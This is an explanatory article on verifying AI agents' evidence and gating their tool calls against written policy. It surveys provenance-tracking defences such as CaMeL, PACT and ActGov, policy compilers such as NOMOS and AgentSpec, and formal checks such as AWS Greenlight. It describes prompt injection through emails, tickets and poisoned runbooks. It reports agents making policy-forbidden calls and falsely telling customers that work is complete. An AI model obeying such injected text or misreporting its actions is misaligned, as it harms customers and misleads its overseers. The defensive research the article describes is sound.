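Before it acts, an agent usually searches for a runbook, reads recent logs or queries a database, and adds what it finds to the model's input. Developers often call the resulting decision "grounded", but Theodorakopoulos and Theodoropoulou object that retrieval only produces candidate evidence. A search tool returns documents that resemble the query, and a runbook for last year's version of a service can resemble it closely. They suggest that such a runbook may be less useful than having no runbook.

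In the kettle case, a carrier's scan is relevant evidence, but an agent that finds one still has to establish that the carrier would know where this parcel is, that the scan is recent, that no other record contradicts it, and that a scan is enough to justify a payout.

### Authority, freshness, agreement and sufficiency

Which source is authoritative depends on the fact being checked. The carrier's system is authoritative on where the parcel is, and the shop's payment ledger on whether somebody has already paid. The customer's message is the best evidence of what she wants. A checker therefore needs to know which source to rely on for each fact, because a single ranking from best to worst would be wrong for some facts. The table summarizes what Theodorakopoulos and Theodoropoulou say about the usual sources in operations.

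| Source | What it can support | What it can't establish alone |
|---|---|---|
| Metrics | That something changed, and when | Why it changed |
| Logs and request traces | What a component reported at some step | That nothing else happened, because coverage is uneven and traces are only samples |
| Change records and configuration history | What somebody changed through the official process | That nobody made a change outside it |
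| Tickets and runbooks | How people handled similar problems, and where to look next | The present state of the system |

Even a log line from the right component needs care, since its meaning can change from one software version to the next.

How quickly evidence goes stale depends on how fast the fact it records can change. During an outage, a ten-minute-old reading of response times is nearly worthless, but a ten-minute-old record of a release is still accurate because the release did happen. A runbook written yesterday is stale if this morning's release changed what it describes, so a check should compare the runbook's date with the date of the last change to the system. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that applies this idea to data. Before each decision, the gate takes a snapshot of the official records and gives it a revision number. A customer's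 confirmation can be used only once, and only for the exact proposal she saw and the revision that proposal was based on.

Agreement between sources is useful only if they are independent. If two sources are each wrong 5% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in 0.25% of cases, but if they copy from the same feed, both will be wrong in 5%. A dashboard and an alert that read the same sensor count as one source, and so do a ticket and the agent's summary of it. Disagreement is harder to interpret. Theodorakopoulos and Theodoropoulou warn that signals can diverge for harmless reasons, so a strict agreement test will reject some good decisions. It helps to decide in advance which source prevails for a given fact and which conflicts require the agent to stop.

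Evidence that passes all these tests is still insufficient if any signal that the particular action requires is missing. In operations some signals are nearly always missing, and a program may treat a missing answer as a reassuring one. Suppose the refund agent must check that nobody has already paid the refund. If the payment database fails to respond and the program receives an empty list, it may conclude that no refund exists and pay a second time. Sankar and colleagues' gate treats missing or malformed data as an error, distinct from the answer "no", and blocks the call if there is an error in any relevant part of the policy.

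### Setting a sufficiency threshold

Theodorakopoulos and Theodoropoulou propose that people who know the system should list the required signals, their maximum ages and the conditions for abstaining, and then test the list on past incidents. They expect the threshold to differ between kinds of decision. For an agent that restarts stuck servers, the list might be:

- a memory reading, at most one minute old;
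- the server's error log, complete to within the last five minutes;
- the deployment status, at most one minute old, since a restart halfway through an update can leave the server broken;
- the health of the standby server, at most 30 seconds old.

The team then replays past incidents, giving the agent only the information that was available at the time. This invented example uses 200 incidents. A wrong restart costs 1,000 euros, and a needless abstention costs 40 euros of an engineer's time.

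| Signals required | Wrong restarts | Needless abstentions | Total cost in euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory reading only | 20 | 3 | 20,120 |
| Memory reading and deployment status | 6 | 12 | 6,480 |
| All four | 4 | 45 | 5,800 |

Requiring the deployment status is clearly worthwhile, but the case for requiring the other two signals is much weaker. Requiring them prevents two wrong restarts, which saves 2,000 euros, but causes 33 more abstentions, so it is worthwhile only if an abstention costs less than about 61 euros. An abstention probably costs more than that at night, when it means waking somebody. A difference of two restarts in 200 incidents could also easily be chance.

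Replays can make the agent look better than it is. If the ticket for an old incident includes the closing note, the agent can read the cause there, a problem that Theodorakopoulos and Theodoropoulou call replay leakage. Also, if engineers solved an incident without a restart, it is often unclear what a restart would have done, so somebody has to judge those cases by hand.

The team should also test the agent with signals removed. If the team deletes the deployment status from 50 incidents and the agent restarts the server anyway, the requirement for that signal is not being enforced. Feeding in contradictory readings tests the agreement rule. When the system or its monitoring changes, the results go out of date and the team has to set the threshold again.

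### Why the agent's own word is not evidence

An agent may write "the customer has confirmed the exchange" because she confirmed it, or because the agent misread her, assumed she had agreed, or picked the sentence up from a document. The sentence looks the same in each case, so a check that relies on it alone can't establish whether she confirmed. The support-desk rule of Jin and colleagues has this weakness because it lets a reply go out if the model reports a confidence of at least 0.9.

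The agent's statements can still be useful leads. If it names the latest release as a possible cause, that is a reason to check whether the change record supports the claim.

Sankar and colleagues built a gate that treats every call an agent proposes as untrusted data. The gate looks up the facts itself and gets the customer's confirmation through a separate trusted channel. They tested it with five fairly small models on simulated customer service, where it stopped 1,702 calls. Of these, 338 were changes the customer had not confirmed and 268 involved something the customer did not own, with some calls in both groups. Without the gate, the agents carried out at least 33 calls that the policy forbids, and with it they carried out none. Adding a gate that also explained its refusals reduced the share of tasks completed only from 72.7% to 70.9%.

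Prompt injection is one way a false statement gets into an agent's reasoning. It happens when the agent treats text in something it reads, such as a web page, an email, a ticket or a log line, as an instruction. Security researchers treat this as an attack on the model, and it is also a failure to handle evidence correctly. An email is good evidence of what its sender wrote, but it has no authority over what the agent should do. A system that tracks where each piece of text came from can enforce that distinction even when the model fails to.

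### Tracing each value in a tool call

The arguments of a tool call are values such as a recipient, an amount or a file path. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a 2026 survey of evidence tracing, says that a record of a call should include the tool, its arguments, its result and the later steps that used the result. To judge the evidence behind a call, a checker mainly needs the link from each argument to its source.

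Whether a value is acceptable depends on how the agent will use it as well as where it came from. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to her boss. The page has to determine the body of the email but must not determine the recipient. A single rule for the whole tool call would either block the task or leave the recipient open to manipulation. The paper's system, PACT, therefore gives each argument a role, such as target, command or content, and sets a minimum level of trust for each role.

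PACT labels every value with the set of its origins, O, and a trust level, τ. When the agent combines two values, the result gets the label

(O₁ ∪ O₂, min(τ₁, τ₂)),

which means all the origins of both and the lower of the two trust levels. If a refund multiplies a price from the order database by a quantity from a customer's email, the amount is only as trustworthy as the email. In a controlled test, PACT blocked every attack, but only 80% of them once the researchers stopped it from carrying origins over from one step to the next.

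A language model's output doesn't show which words in its context produced a value, so PACT has to infer the origin, by matching text where possible and otherwise by using another model. On 20 real tools, it identified the origin correctly 77.4% of the time, which is low for something a security rule depends on.

### CaMeL and its successors

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, avoids most of this guessing by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

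1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes the plan as a short program.
2. A second, quarantined model has no tools. It reads untrusted material and extracts items from it, such as an address from an email.
3. An interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its sources and with who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy function inspects the arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

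An instruction hidden in an email can still change the address that the quarantined model extracts, but it can't add a step to the plan. The tag shows that the address came from the email, so a policy can block anything sent there.

CaMeL is less flexible because its privileged model plans before any model has read the material. Estimates of how many tasks it can still complete vary widely. AgentDojo is a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with injected instructions in the tools' output. *ConfGuard* (2026), a paper on maintenance agents, reports that CaMeL completes 77% of the benchmark's tasks. Fan and colleagues measured about 30% with the three strongest models they tried, which completed 46% to 60% with no defence. PACT completed 38% to 46% with the same models, and both systems blocked all the attacks. Results seem to depend heavily on the model and on who builds the version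 being tested, so no single figure reliably predicts how much CaMeL would reduce task completion in practice.

Later work addresses weaknesses in this design. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that it trusts the user's initial prompt, and that an attacker may still manipulate outputs or learn secrets through side channels such as timing. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) still controls information flow but lets a single agent alternate between acting and observing, while a separate trusted model processes confidential content. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) puts the tags into a small formal language, with a theorem that can guarantee limits on how changes to untrusted inputs affect outputs. CaMeLoT checks the whole plan before any tool runs, so it can enforce rules about the order and completion of steps. For example, a rule can require approval before the agent cuts a server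 off from the network, or require that an open ticket eventually be closed.

The tags can also get lost when one agent delegates to another. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found that three agents, each protected by CaMeL, were not secure together, because one agent's output became part of the next agent's trusted request. Their protocol sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the new protocol. The last improvement is small, but it closes a gap that an attacker who knew of it could use repeatedly.

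### ActGov: a model describes the call and fixed rules decide

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent plan freely and checks each call as the agent makes it. A program converts the call and its context into a fixed set of records. It computes most of them directly, such as whether the action deletes something. For a few, a language model must choose from a short list. The list for an argument's origin has six entries: a target the user named, a trusted document belonging to the task, something derived from the task's context, untrusted injected content, text the model generated, and unknown.

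Fixed policies then compare the records with what the task permits, without further input from the model. One rule denies a call if its target came from injected content, and another can require approval if the model generated the value itself.

A language model also drafts the policies, but administrators review them and a solver called Z3 tests them before deployment. Z3 searches all possible combinations of records for one where the policies would permit something a safety requirement forbids. If it finds one, the policies go back for repair. The search runs offline, so it doesn't slow down individual decisions.

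The researchers tested ActGov on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, where agents often have to find the right target in outside material. These are the results with the DeepSeek-v4-pro model.

| Test | Policies built from | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDyn | No defence | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| AgentDyn | AgentDyn | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| AgentDyn | AgentDojo | 10.0% | 0% |
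| AgentDojo | No defence | 87.8% | 6.1% |
| AgentDojo | AgentDojo | 75.5% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | AgentDyn | 22.4% | 0% |

On familiar kinds of task, ActGov stopped nearly all attacks but lowered the task completion rate by 12 to 17 percentage points. With another model, Qwen3.6-flash, it did not lower the rate on AgentDyn. The researchers' adaptation of CaMeL completed no AgentDyn tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, ActGov's policies blocked almost everything, which is safe but of little use to an organisation whose agents keep getting new tools.

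Z3 also can't check whether the records are true. If the model labels an address from an injected message as a trusted document, the rules will work as designed and let the call through. Zhang and colleagues' tests measure the whole system, so they don't show how often the model picks the right label. Choosing one of six labels is easier than judging whether an action is safe, and the low attack rates suggest the model does it fairly well. But the label is still a model's judgement, and PACT's 77.4% is a reason not to assume it is right.

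### Poisoned runbooks and wrong records

Tracking origins helps least when the bad information is in a source everyone trusts. Someone who can edit the shop's runbooks can insert a harmful step, or gradually make an unsafe practice look normal. The runbook then passes the authority test, and its recent edit date makes it look fresh. Theodorakopoulos and Theodoropoulou say that better retrieval won't prevent this. They recommend version histories, review of edits and a record of which documents influenced each decision. Checks on the live system also help, unless they come from the same runbook.

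Honest mistakes have the same effect. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send a summary "to my manager". The agent takes the legal team's address from the company directory, so the summary goes to the wrong people even though the source is trusted and nobody has attacked anything. The researchers built 50 such cases, and all of them passed a check on origin alone.

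A stricter check, modelled on CaMeL, required each value to appear word for word in the user's request. It blocked all 50 bad calls, but it also refused 16 of 50 legitimate tasks in which the user had referred to someone or something by another name. The researchers' own system, IntentFlow, looks up such names in a directory and compares the result with what the user authorized. It blocked all the bad calls and none of the good ones. However, the researchers gave it a correct statement of each user's intent, which a real system would have to work out. They also compiled the directory by hand, and if it listed the wrong manager, IntentFlow would approve the wrong address.

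*ConfGuard* tests the value itself against a physical model of the machine that the agent maintains. A reading that the machine could not physically produce is suspect even if it comes from the official sensor. Origin checks and physical checks catch different errors, but they can reject the same call, since a value can be both forged and impossible. The paper's claim that they reject disjoint sets of calls is therefore too strong. It makes sense to use both checks where a physical model exists, but there is no comparable model for a fact such as who somebody's manager is.

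Some errors will get past every test of evidence. Sankar and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only if the observations faithfully reflect the real system, and this is also true of the other designs. If the ledger is wrong and every other record copies from it, the evidence will be false even though it is authoritative, fresh and consistent. A checker should therefore read the system itself, where it can, instead of a record about it.

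### The evidence for the rollback

At 14:07, when the gate holds the rollback of the payment service, the evidence looks like this.

| Source | Age | What it supports | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout metrics | 20 seconds | Checkout has been slow since 14:02 | They don't identify the cause |
| Payment service logs | 1 minute | Payment requests are timing out | Several different causes would produce the same timeouts |
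| Change record for version 41 | 9 minutes | The release changed the database schema | It doesn't say whether version 40 can use the new schema |
| The database's own description of its schema | 10 seconds | The new schema is in place | It has the same gap |
| Runbook | 7 months | Rolling back is the usual remedy after a bad release | It says that releases never change the schema |
| The agent's summary | 1 minute | Nothing by itself | "The release caused the slowdown" is a guess |

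The change record contradicts the runbook, which predates the schema change. The change record has more authority on this point, and the database independently confirms it. The shop's threshold for a rollback also requires a test of the old version against the current schema, and nobody has run one. The evidence is therefore insufficient, and the request to the on-call engineer lists compatibility as "not checked".

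## Turning written policy into rules that test each tool call

An organisation's policy may forbid an action even when the evidence for it is good. Most policies are written for people, and developers often paste them into the agent's prompt and rely on the model to apply them before each action.

Many tools don't check whether a call follows policy. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied agents that handle customer requests at a simulated airline. The airline's cancellation tool checks that a booking exists and then cancels it, even if policy forbids cancelling that kind of ticket. In 78% of one small model's failures, the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported an error. The agent may then tell the customer that everything is done, and a manager who reads the transcript would have no reason to doubt it.

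### How a gate handles one call

A gate applies the policy at the moment the agent makes the call. It works in five steps.

1. A program between the agent and its tools intercepts the call, for instance a request to cancel booking 7315, before the tool runs.
2. The gate reads the call's arguments and looks up the facts it needs in a trusted source. Here it fetches the booking from the airline's database.
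3. It evaluates a predicate, a condition that is either true or false for those arguments and facts.
4. It returns a verdict. If it allows the call, the tool runs with the original arguments. If it rejects the call, the tool never runs.
5. After a rejection, the agent receives the reason in place of the tool's result, so it can look for another way to do the task.

Reddy and colleagues write the gate as a function,

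g(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}.

The function always returns the same verdict for the same inputs. It doesn't call a language model or change the database. When several gates apply, a program runs them in order until one rejects the call.

A gate can fail, for example if the database times out during a check. The gates in this study then let the call through, so that a bug in a gate can't stop correct work. That is reasonable in an experiment but a poor choice for payments or deletions, because an outage would remove the protection without anybody noticing. Sankar and colleagues' gate, described earlier, blocks the call when it fails.

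Some tools already enforce the policy. In a simulated shop from the same benchmark, the cancellation tool rejects any order that is no longer pending and returns an error to the agent. With gates added there, successful runs fell from 40 to 37 out of 64. The drop could be due to chance, but Reddy and colleagues attribute most of it to a bug that blocked corrected second attempts. An organisation that owns the tool can put the rule inside it. A separate gate makes more sense for tools the organisation can't change, or when several tools share a rule.

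### One rule in full

This is an invented cancellation policy for an airline.

> Staff may cancel a booking within 24 hours of purchase. After that, they may cancel it only if it is in business class or includes cancellation insurance. They may never cancel a booking after one of its flights has departed.

As code, the rule is short.

```python
def check_cancellation(args, db, now):
    booking = db.get_booking(args["booking_id"])
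    if booking is None:
        return reject("There is no booking with this number.")
    if any(flight.departure <= now for flight in booking.flights):
        return reject("A flight in this booking has already departed.")
    if now - booking.purchased_at <= timedelta(hours=24):
        return allow()
    if booking.cabin == "business" or booking.insured:
        return allow()
    return reject("Bought over 24 hours ago, not business, not insured.")
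```

Suppose a customer with an uninsured economy ticket tells the agent that she bought it last night. The database shows that she bought it three days ago, so the gate rejects the cancellation even if the agent believes her. Reddy and colleagues tested agents on a similar task, in which the customer gives false information to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents with gates handled it correctly in all 16 runs, while agents without them succeeded at most once in 16.

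Writing the code forces someone to settle points that the written policy leaves open. This version treats a booking that is exactly 24 hours old as inside the limit. It also compares the current time with the departure time in the booking. If that is the scheduled time, a delayed aircraft still on the ground counts as departed once that time passes. A programmer may well make both choices without asking the airline's lawyers, who might disagree with either.

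Insurance is harder to check because a policy usually covers only certain reasons for cancelling, such as illness, and the database can confirm that the customer has insurance but not that she is ill. The code also doesn't check whether the person asking owns the booking, which needs a separate rule.

### Which policies a machine can enforce

*Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) proposes four questions for deciding whether a requirement belongs in a gate, and names the test ODTA after its four criteria.

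- Observability: can the system detect the relevant event before the action or as it happens?
- Decidability: is the rule clear enough for a program to apply without unacceptable ambiguity?
- Timeliness: can the check come early enough to reduce the risk without defeating the task?
- Attestability: if enforcement is imperfect, can somebody reconstruct from the records whether the agent kept the rule?

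If O, D, T and A stand for a yes to each question, the test sorts requirements like this:

- O ∧ D ∧ T: a candidate for a gate at run time;
- A ∧ ¬(O ∧ D ∧ T): a requirement to check mainly from the records afterwards.

Two more classes remain. One covers requirements that depend on human judgement, usually because decidability is low. The other covers requirements that the organisation can meet only through the system's design. Koch and Wellbrock apply the test to an agent that buys supplies for a company.

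| Requirement | Where it belongs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved vendors may receive purchase orders | Gate | The vendor and the approved list are known before the order goes out |
| A person must approve purchases above a set amount | Gate, with a record of the approval | The amount and the approval are both data |
| The agent may reach only purchasing systems | Design and gate | Restricted credentials do most of the work |
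| The ranking of suppliers should be fair and open to challenge | Human judgement, with later audits | People disagree about what is fair |
| Others must be able to attribute and replay every change | Audit, from data captured at run time | Somebody can judge this only from the record |

In the airline policy, the 24-hour limit passes the first three questions, but an instruction to treat bereaved customers generously fails on decidability. Splitting such a policy is often the best solution. The gate can allow cancellations under the clear rules and require a person's approval for any others, so for those it only has to test whether an approval exists. Where a policy depends on the meaning of a text, a model judge may also help.

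A rule that belongs in a gate can still be attached badly. In one of Koch and Wellbrock's examples, the agent reads an outdated vendor record and sends an order to a supplier the company no longer approves, because no check ran when the order went out. In another, a gate blocks every vendor outside the catalogue, including one needed in an emergency, a case that should have gone through an exception procedure. Koch and Wellbrock describe many requirements with low decidability as misplaced runtime rules, which seems a better diagnosis than calling the gate defective.

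The test is a way of organising the discussion and has no experimental support yet. Koch and Wellbrock derived it from 24 hand-coded sources, and they say future work should test whether different people sort the same requirement the same way. The answers are also less clear-cut than the formulas suggest, since whether a requirement is "clear enough for a program" depends on how serious an error would be.

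### Why translation is the weak step

A person or a model must still translate a policy that passes the test from prose into a formal rule. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, calls this translation the bottleneck for the whole field.

Their main figures come from a benchmark called Planetarium. It tests whether a model can translate planning problems from ordinary English into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal language that planning programs can read. With no worked examples, GPT-4o produced valid PDDL 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of its translations were semantically correct, meaning they described the same problem as the reference answer. The best model trained specifically for the task reached 34.2%.

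A syntax check can't find these errors because it tests only whether the text follows the language's grammar. If a problem asks for the red block on top of the blue one, a translation that puts the blue block on top of the red one is still valid PDDL. About three in four of GPT-4o's syntactically valid translations were wrong in some way. Changing `<=` to `>=` in the 24-hour line of the cancellation rule also gives code that runs without an error, but it would allow nearly all the late cancellations that the airline forbids and block most of the early ones that it permits.

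This kind of reversal has happened in practice. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, found that an early version of their policy compiler sometimes produced rules that blocked the permitted case. A more powerful verifier later in the process would not help. As Dantas and colleagues point out, it would correctly report that a plan satisfies the wrong formula, and people might then trust the plan more.

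The Planetarium figures are a reason for caution about the method, but they don't estimate its error rate on company policies. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models probably do better. A planning problem also has many parts that all have to be right, while a policy clause may be a single sentence. But each benchmark problem has a known correct answer, and company policies often contain unresolved gaps. The survey rates the certainty of seven of its nine main findings as very low, because each rests on one or two studies in narrow areas.

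Vendors' accuracy figures can exclude wording that has more than one reading. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* cites up to 99% accuracy for a service that uses formal logic to check a model's answers, but the figure applies only to "unambiguous translations" from natural language to logic.

The best protection is probably a set of decided cases, written by somebody who knows the policy and hasn't seen the code. For the cancellation rule, four go a long way:

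- an uninsured economy ticket bought 23 hours ago (allow);
- the same ticket bought 25 hours ago (reject);
- an insured ticket bought 25 hours ago (allow);
- a ticket bought two hours ago for a flight that left one hour ago (reject).

The reversed `>=` fails the first two. The cases would not reveal a clause that everybody forgot.

### Triggers, predicates and enforcement actions

A small language made for such rules can make translation easier. AgentSpec, which Wang, Poskitt and Sun published in 2025, is the best-known example. Each rule has a trigger (the event that activates it), one or more predicates to test, and an enforcement action to take if they hold. A refund rule might have the trigger "before the refund tool runs", the predicate "the amount is above 200 euros" and the action "ask a person". Because the action is separate, the shop can start by only logging large refunds and later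 block them without changing the condition.

According to Dantas and colleagues, AgentSpec's rules prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by agents that write code. In tests, the rules also eliminated all hazardous actions by embodied agents, which control a body such as a household robot, and achieved full compliance in autonomous driving. Each rule took milliseconds to evaluate. The survey rates the study at moderate risk of bias, grouping it with papers that used curated benchmarks, covered few domains and had not been independently replicated. A score of 100% on a curated set mostly shows that the rules covered the hazards in that set.

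The results were worse when a language model wrote the rules. Yu and colleagues report that, for embodied agents, AgentSpec's model-written rules had a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%. The rules were nearly always right when they flagged an action, but they missed about 29% of the actions they should have flagged. An organisation that reviews only the alerts could measure the precision but would not notice the missed actions.

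### Four hand-written gates for an airline

Reddy and colleagues wrote their rules by hand, as short Python functions, and asked whether such gates could raise the number of tasks an agent completes. A gate can help by rejecting an action that would make the task fail, such as wrongly cancelling a booking, while the agent can still do something else. People often assume otherwise because a gate can only stop actions.

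The experiment used the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes a database. Four gates checked cancellations, baggage charges, changes to the number of passengers, and whether the agent had read a record before writing to it. An agent using the small model GPT-4o-mini attempted each of the 50 tasks five times with the gates and five times without them. With the gates, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. In a second round with 15 new runs per task, it rose from 30.8% to 43.1%, so the gain was not due to chance. The share of tasks that the agent completed in all five runs rose from 8% to 26%, which may matter more to a business that relies on the agent.

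Most of the gain came from tasks in which a gate rejected something. On those 26 tasks, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be due to chance.

To test the gates, the researchers compared each blocked call with the benchmark's reference solution. They counted a block as false if the reference solution made the same change as the blocked call. They tested a fifth gate, for the cheapest fare class, in addition to the four.

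| Gate | Calls blocked | False blocks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 0 | 100% |
| Read before write | 90 | 20 | 78% |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 40 | 5% |
| Basic economy fares | 18 | 3 | 83% |
| Passenger count | 9 | 0 | 100% |

The cancellation gate accounted for almost all the gain. When the researchers removed the five gates one at a time, only removing this one lowered the success rate. The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42, even though people wrote it by hand with the policy in front of them. The overall improvement of 12 points would have hidden these errors. A deterministic rule repeats its mistake whenever the same facts come up, so somebody has to measure each gate separately.

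A stronger model, GPT-5.2, improved from 61.2% to 71.6% with the same gates. The researchers call this result suggestive because they didn't repeat the test and the true gain could be close to zero. Results on three tasks also got worse after gates blocked something, so gates tuned on one model may block too much with another. Even when a gate blocks correctly, the agent may not finish the task. In one task, GPT-4o-mini kept getting the same rejection and failed all five times.

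The researchers wrote the gates from the policy but tested them on the same tasks they had used to develop them. They didn't test whether a more emphatic prompt would have worked as well, at least when nobody deceives the agent. They also didn't separate the effect of blocking a call from the effect of telling the agent why it was blocked. The size of the gain also depends on the choice of tasks. On eight tasks where this kind of failure is common, the gain in the same runs was 30 points instead of 12.4, so a supplier could make the method look more than twice as good by choosing which tasks to report.

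### Compiling a policy automatically

A person can write four gates by hand, but a company may have hundreds of rules that change every month. NOMOS, from the company Corners, uses a language model to translate the policy and ordinary programs to check the result.

1. A program splits the policy document into clauses.
2. A language model proposes rules for each clause. It must choose a condition from a fixed list and name the tools the rule applies to. It does this five times, and only rules that a majority of the runs agree on can survive.
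3. Another program checks each proposed rule against the descriptions of the available tools, and repairs or rejects faulty ones.
4. The compiler writes out the surviving rules, each with the sentence of the policy that it came from.

The process is only partly automatic, because people first have to program the conditions on the list. Yu and colleagues prepared 34 conditions for three domains. The model then matches policy clauses to conditions, which is easier than writing code.

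The third step found many faults. A shop's policy required the agent to authenticate the user at the start, and the model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that do the authenticating. No conversation could have got past this rule, so the checker exempted those two tools. Other proposed rules depended on an argument that the tool doesn't take, or required the user's approval to look up a flight. Structural faults like these affected 29 of the 79 rules proposed for the airline and 7 of the 53 for the shop. After merging duplicates from the five runs, the compiler kept 10 rules for the airline and 5 for the shop. It checks for deadlocks one rule at a time, so it can still miss two rules that each block the tool the other depends on.

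A rule can be well formed and still misstate the policy. One telecom policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model turned this into a rule that forbids payment requests when the bill is overdue, which is the only time the agent should send them. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying old transcripts through the rules. The rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in runs where the agent had completed its task. Replay doesn't require another model, but it does require transcripts that contain the relevant action. It also can't identify a rule that is too lenient, because such a rule refuses nothing.

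The NOMOS gate takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages. Like Sankar and colleagues' gate, it doesn't accept the agent's own statements as evidence. Each confirmation covers one attempt, so an agent that retries after an error has to ask the user again.

The gate also distinguishes prohibitions from preconditions. A prohibition blocks a call while some condition holds, and a precondition blocks it until some condition holds. The two give different results when the relevant fact is missing. "Block the refund if the parcel is known to be lost" lets the refund through when nobody knows where the parcel is, but "block the refund until a scan is on file" stops it. Where possible, the compiler turns clauses about confirmation and authorization into preconditions.

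Yu and colleagues tested the gate on τ²-bench with a fairly small open model, Gemma 4 26B. They measured violations with separate rules they had written by hand.

| Domain | Changes that broke the policy, without gate | With gate | Tasks completed, without gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 66.3% | 2.6% | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Shop | 30.8% | 6.9% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

The fall in violations is large and can't plausibly be chance. Neither difference in completed tasks is statistically significant, but the airline gain is significant when a task counts as completed only if the agent succeeds in two, three or four runs of it.

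As in the study by Reddy and colleagues, one rule accounted for most of the blocks. The requirement that the user confirm a change caused 61% of the blocks at the airline and 84% at the shop. The agent's measured violation rate without the gate therefore depends on how strictly one reads that requirement. If one "yes" can cover several announced changes, the rate at the airline is 36.8% instead of 66.3%, and the gate still reduces it to 2.6%.

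The remaining violations came mostly from rules that were missing or didn't cover enough tools. At the shop, 21 of the 40 violations fell under two clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule. A missing rule is the hardest fault to discover because it causes no error message and blocks no legitimate work. The 6.9% also covers only the 11 clauses in the researchers' own checking rules, and the full policy contains others.

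Strict rules can block legitimate tasks in which an agent acts on something it has read. On the Slack tasks of AgentDojo, the injection benchmark described earlier, one compiled rule did not take effect until the researchers added another check to the compiler. The repaired rule reduced successful attacks from 15 in 105 to none, but also reduced the legitimate tasks completed from 57.1% to 14.3%. AgentDojo has no written policy, so the researchers wrote this one themselves.

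Other systems translate policy into code or logical constraints. ToolGuard, by Zwerdling and colleagues, has a language model write guard code for each tool and revises it until it passes tests based on model-written examples of compliance and violation. Code can express conditions that aren't on a predefined list. But if the model misreads a clause, its examples may contain the same misreading, and the code will pass. Winston and colleagues turn policies into logical constraints, with people guiding the translation, and run a solver on every call. Yu and colleagues report that the faults they found in compiled rules did not require a solver or a proof to detect. That conclusion is fair for simple rules on a fixed list, but it doesn't extend to policies in which several conditions and amounts interact.

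### What a proof about a policy covers

When conditions interact, a solver like the one in ActGov can find combinations that no person would think to test. Suppose a shop's agent may refund up to 100 euros to anyone, and any amount to members of its loyalty scheme. The shop also wants every refund above 500 euros to have a manager's approval. Let a be the amount, m mean that the customer is a member and p mean that a manager has approved. The solver looks for values that satisfy

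(a ≤ 100 ∨ m) ∧ a > 500 ∧ ¬p.

It finds a member, a refund of 501 euros and no approval. This combination is a counterexample to the requirement. If the shop limits refunds to members to 500 euros, the formula becomes

(a ≤ 100 ∨ (m ∧ a ≤ 500)) ∧ a > 500 ∧ ¬p,

and no values satisfy it. The solver has then proved the requirement for every possible amount, which no finite number of tests could do.

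Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells this kind of reasoning as a product. Its *Latest AgentCore innovations help customers build, deploy, and scale production-ready AI agents* (2025) announced a deterministic gate that runs outside the agent's code and blocks unauthorized actions. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes a newer service, Greenlight, which has been in preview since December 2026. Greenlight denies access to tools and network destinations unless the team allows them. A language model drafts policies from material the team selects, such as procedures, runbooks and logs of earlier tool calls. Automated reasoning then flags conflicting rules and paths to resources outside the agent's approved access. Before accepting a change, the team can see which recorded calls it would block, much like the replay in NOMOS. Approved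 policies run outside the agent, and UA.News' *AWS launches Greenlight service for controlling AI agents* adds that the agent can neither see nor modify them.

AWS chief executive Matt Garman says in ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* that the logic leaves "no chance of misinterpretation" and no way for an agent to break a specified rule. Shawn Bice, the vice president responsible for AI services, described the guarantee more carefully in an interview with the Czech magazine Computertrends. He said the proof holds only for the policies and system that the organisation has specified and modelled, and that each organisation has to decide which outcomes matter to it.

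Bice's account is the accurate one. Once a rule is in logical form, a program can apply it exactly as written. But a language model can mistranslate the company's prose when turning it into logic, and no proof about the resulting formula would reveal that error. Computertrends says such a proof also doesn't confirm that the organisation chose the right rules.

In the refund example, the proof would remain valid in all of these situations:

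- the manager meant to set the limit at 300 euros and somebody typed 500;
- the customer database wrongly lists someone as a member;
- the agent has another tool that issues store credit, and nobody included it in the model;
- the agent makes two refunds of 400 euros for the same order, which only a rule about earlier actions could stop.

Garman also argued for the product by saying that an agent that errs in 0.1% of steps has only about a 35% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error. If the errors are independent, the chance is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. But a gate stops only errors that break a rule. Even a rigorous proof about refund limits would not prevent an agent from refunding the wrong one of two eligible orders.

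If staff and agents have been breaking an unwritten rule for months, the violation will look normal in the logs, and rules drafted from those logs may allow it. Only the person who approves the draft can correct this. Bice told Computertrends that requirements from legal, financial and other teams may contradict one another. Greenlight can help reveal the contradictions, but people have to resolve them. Bice declined to estimate how long it generally takes to turn a company's policies into rules.

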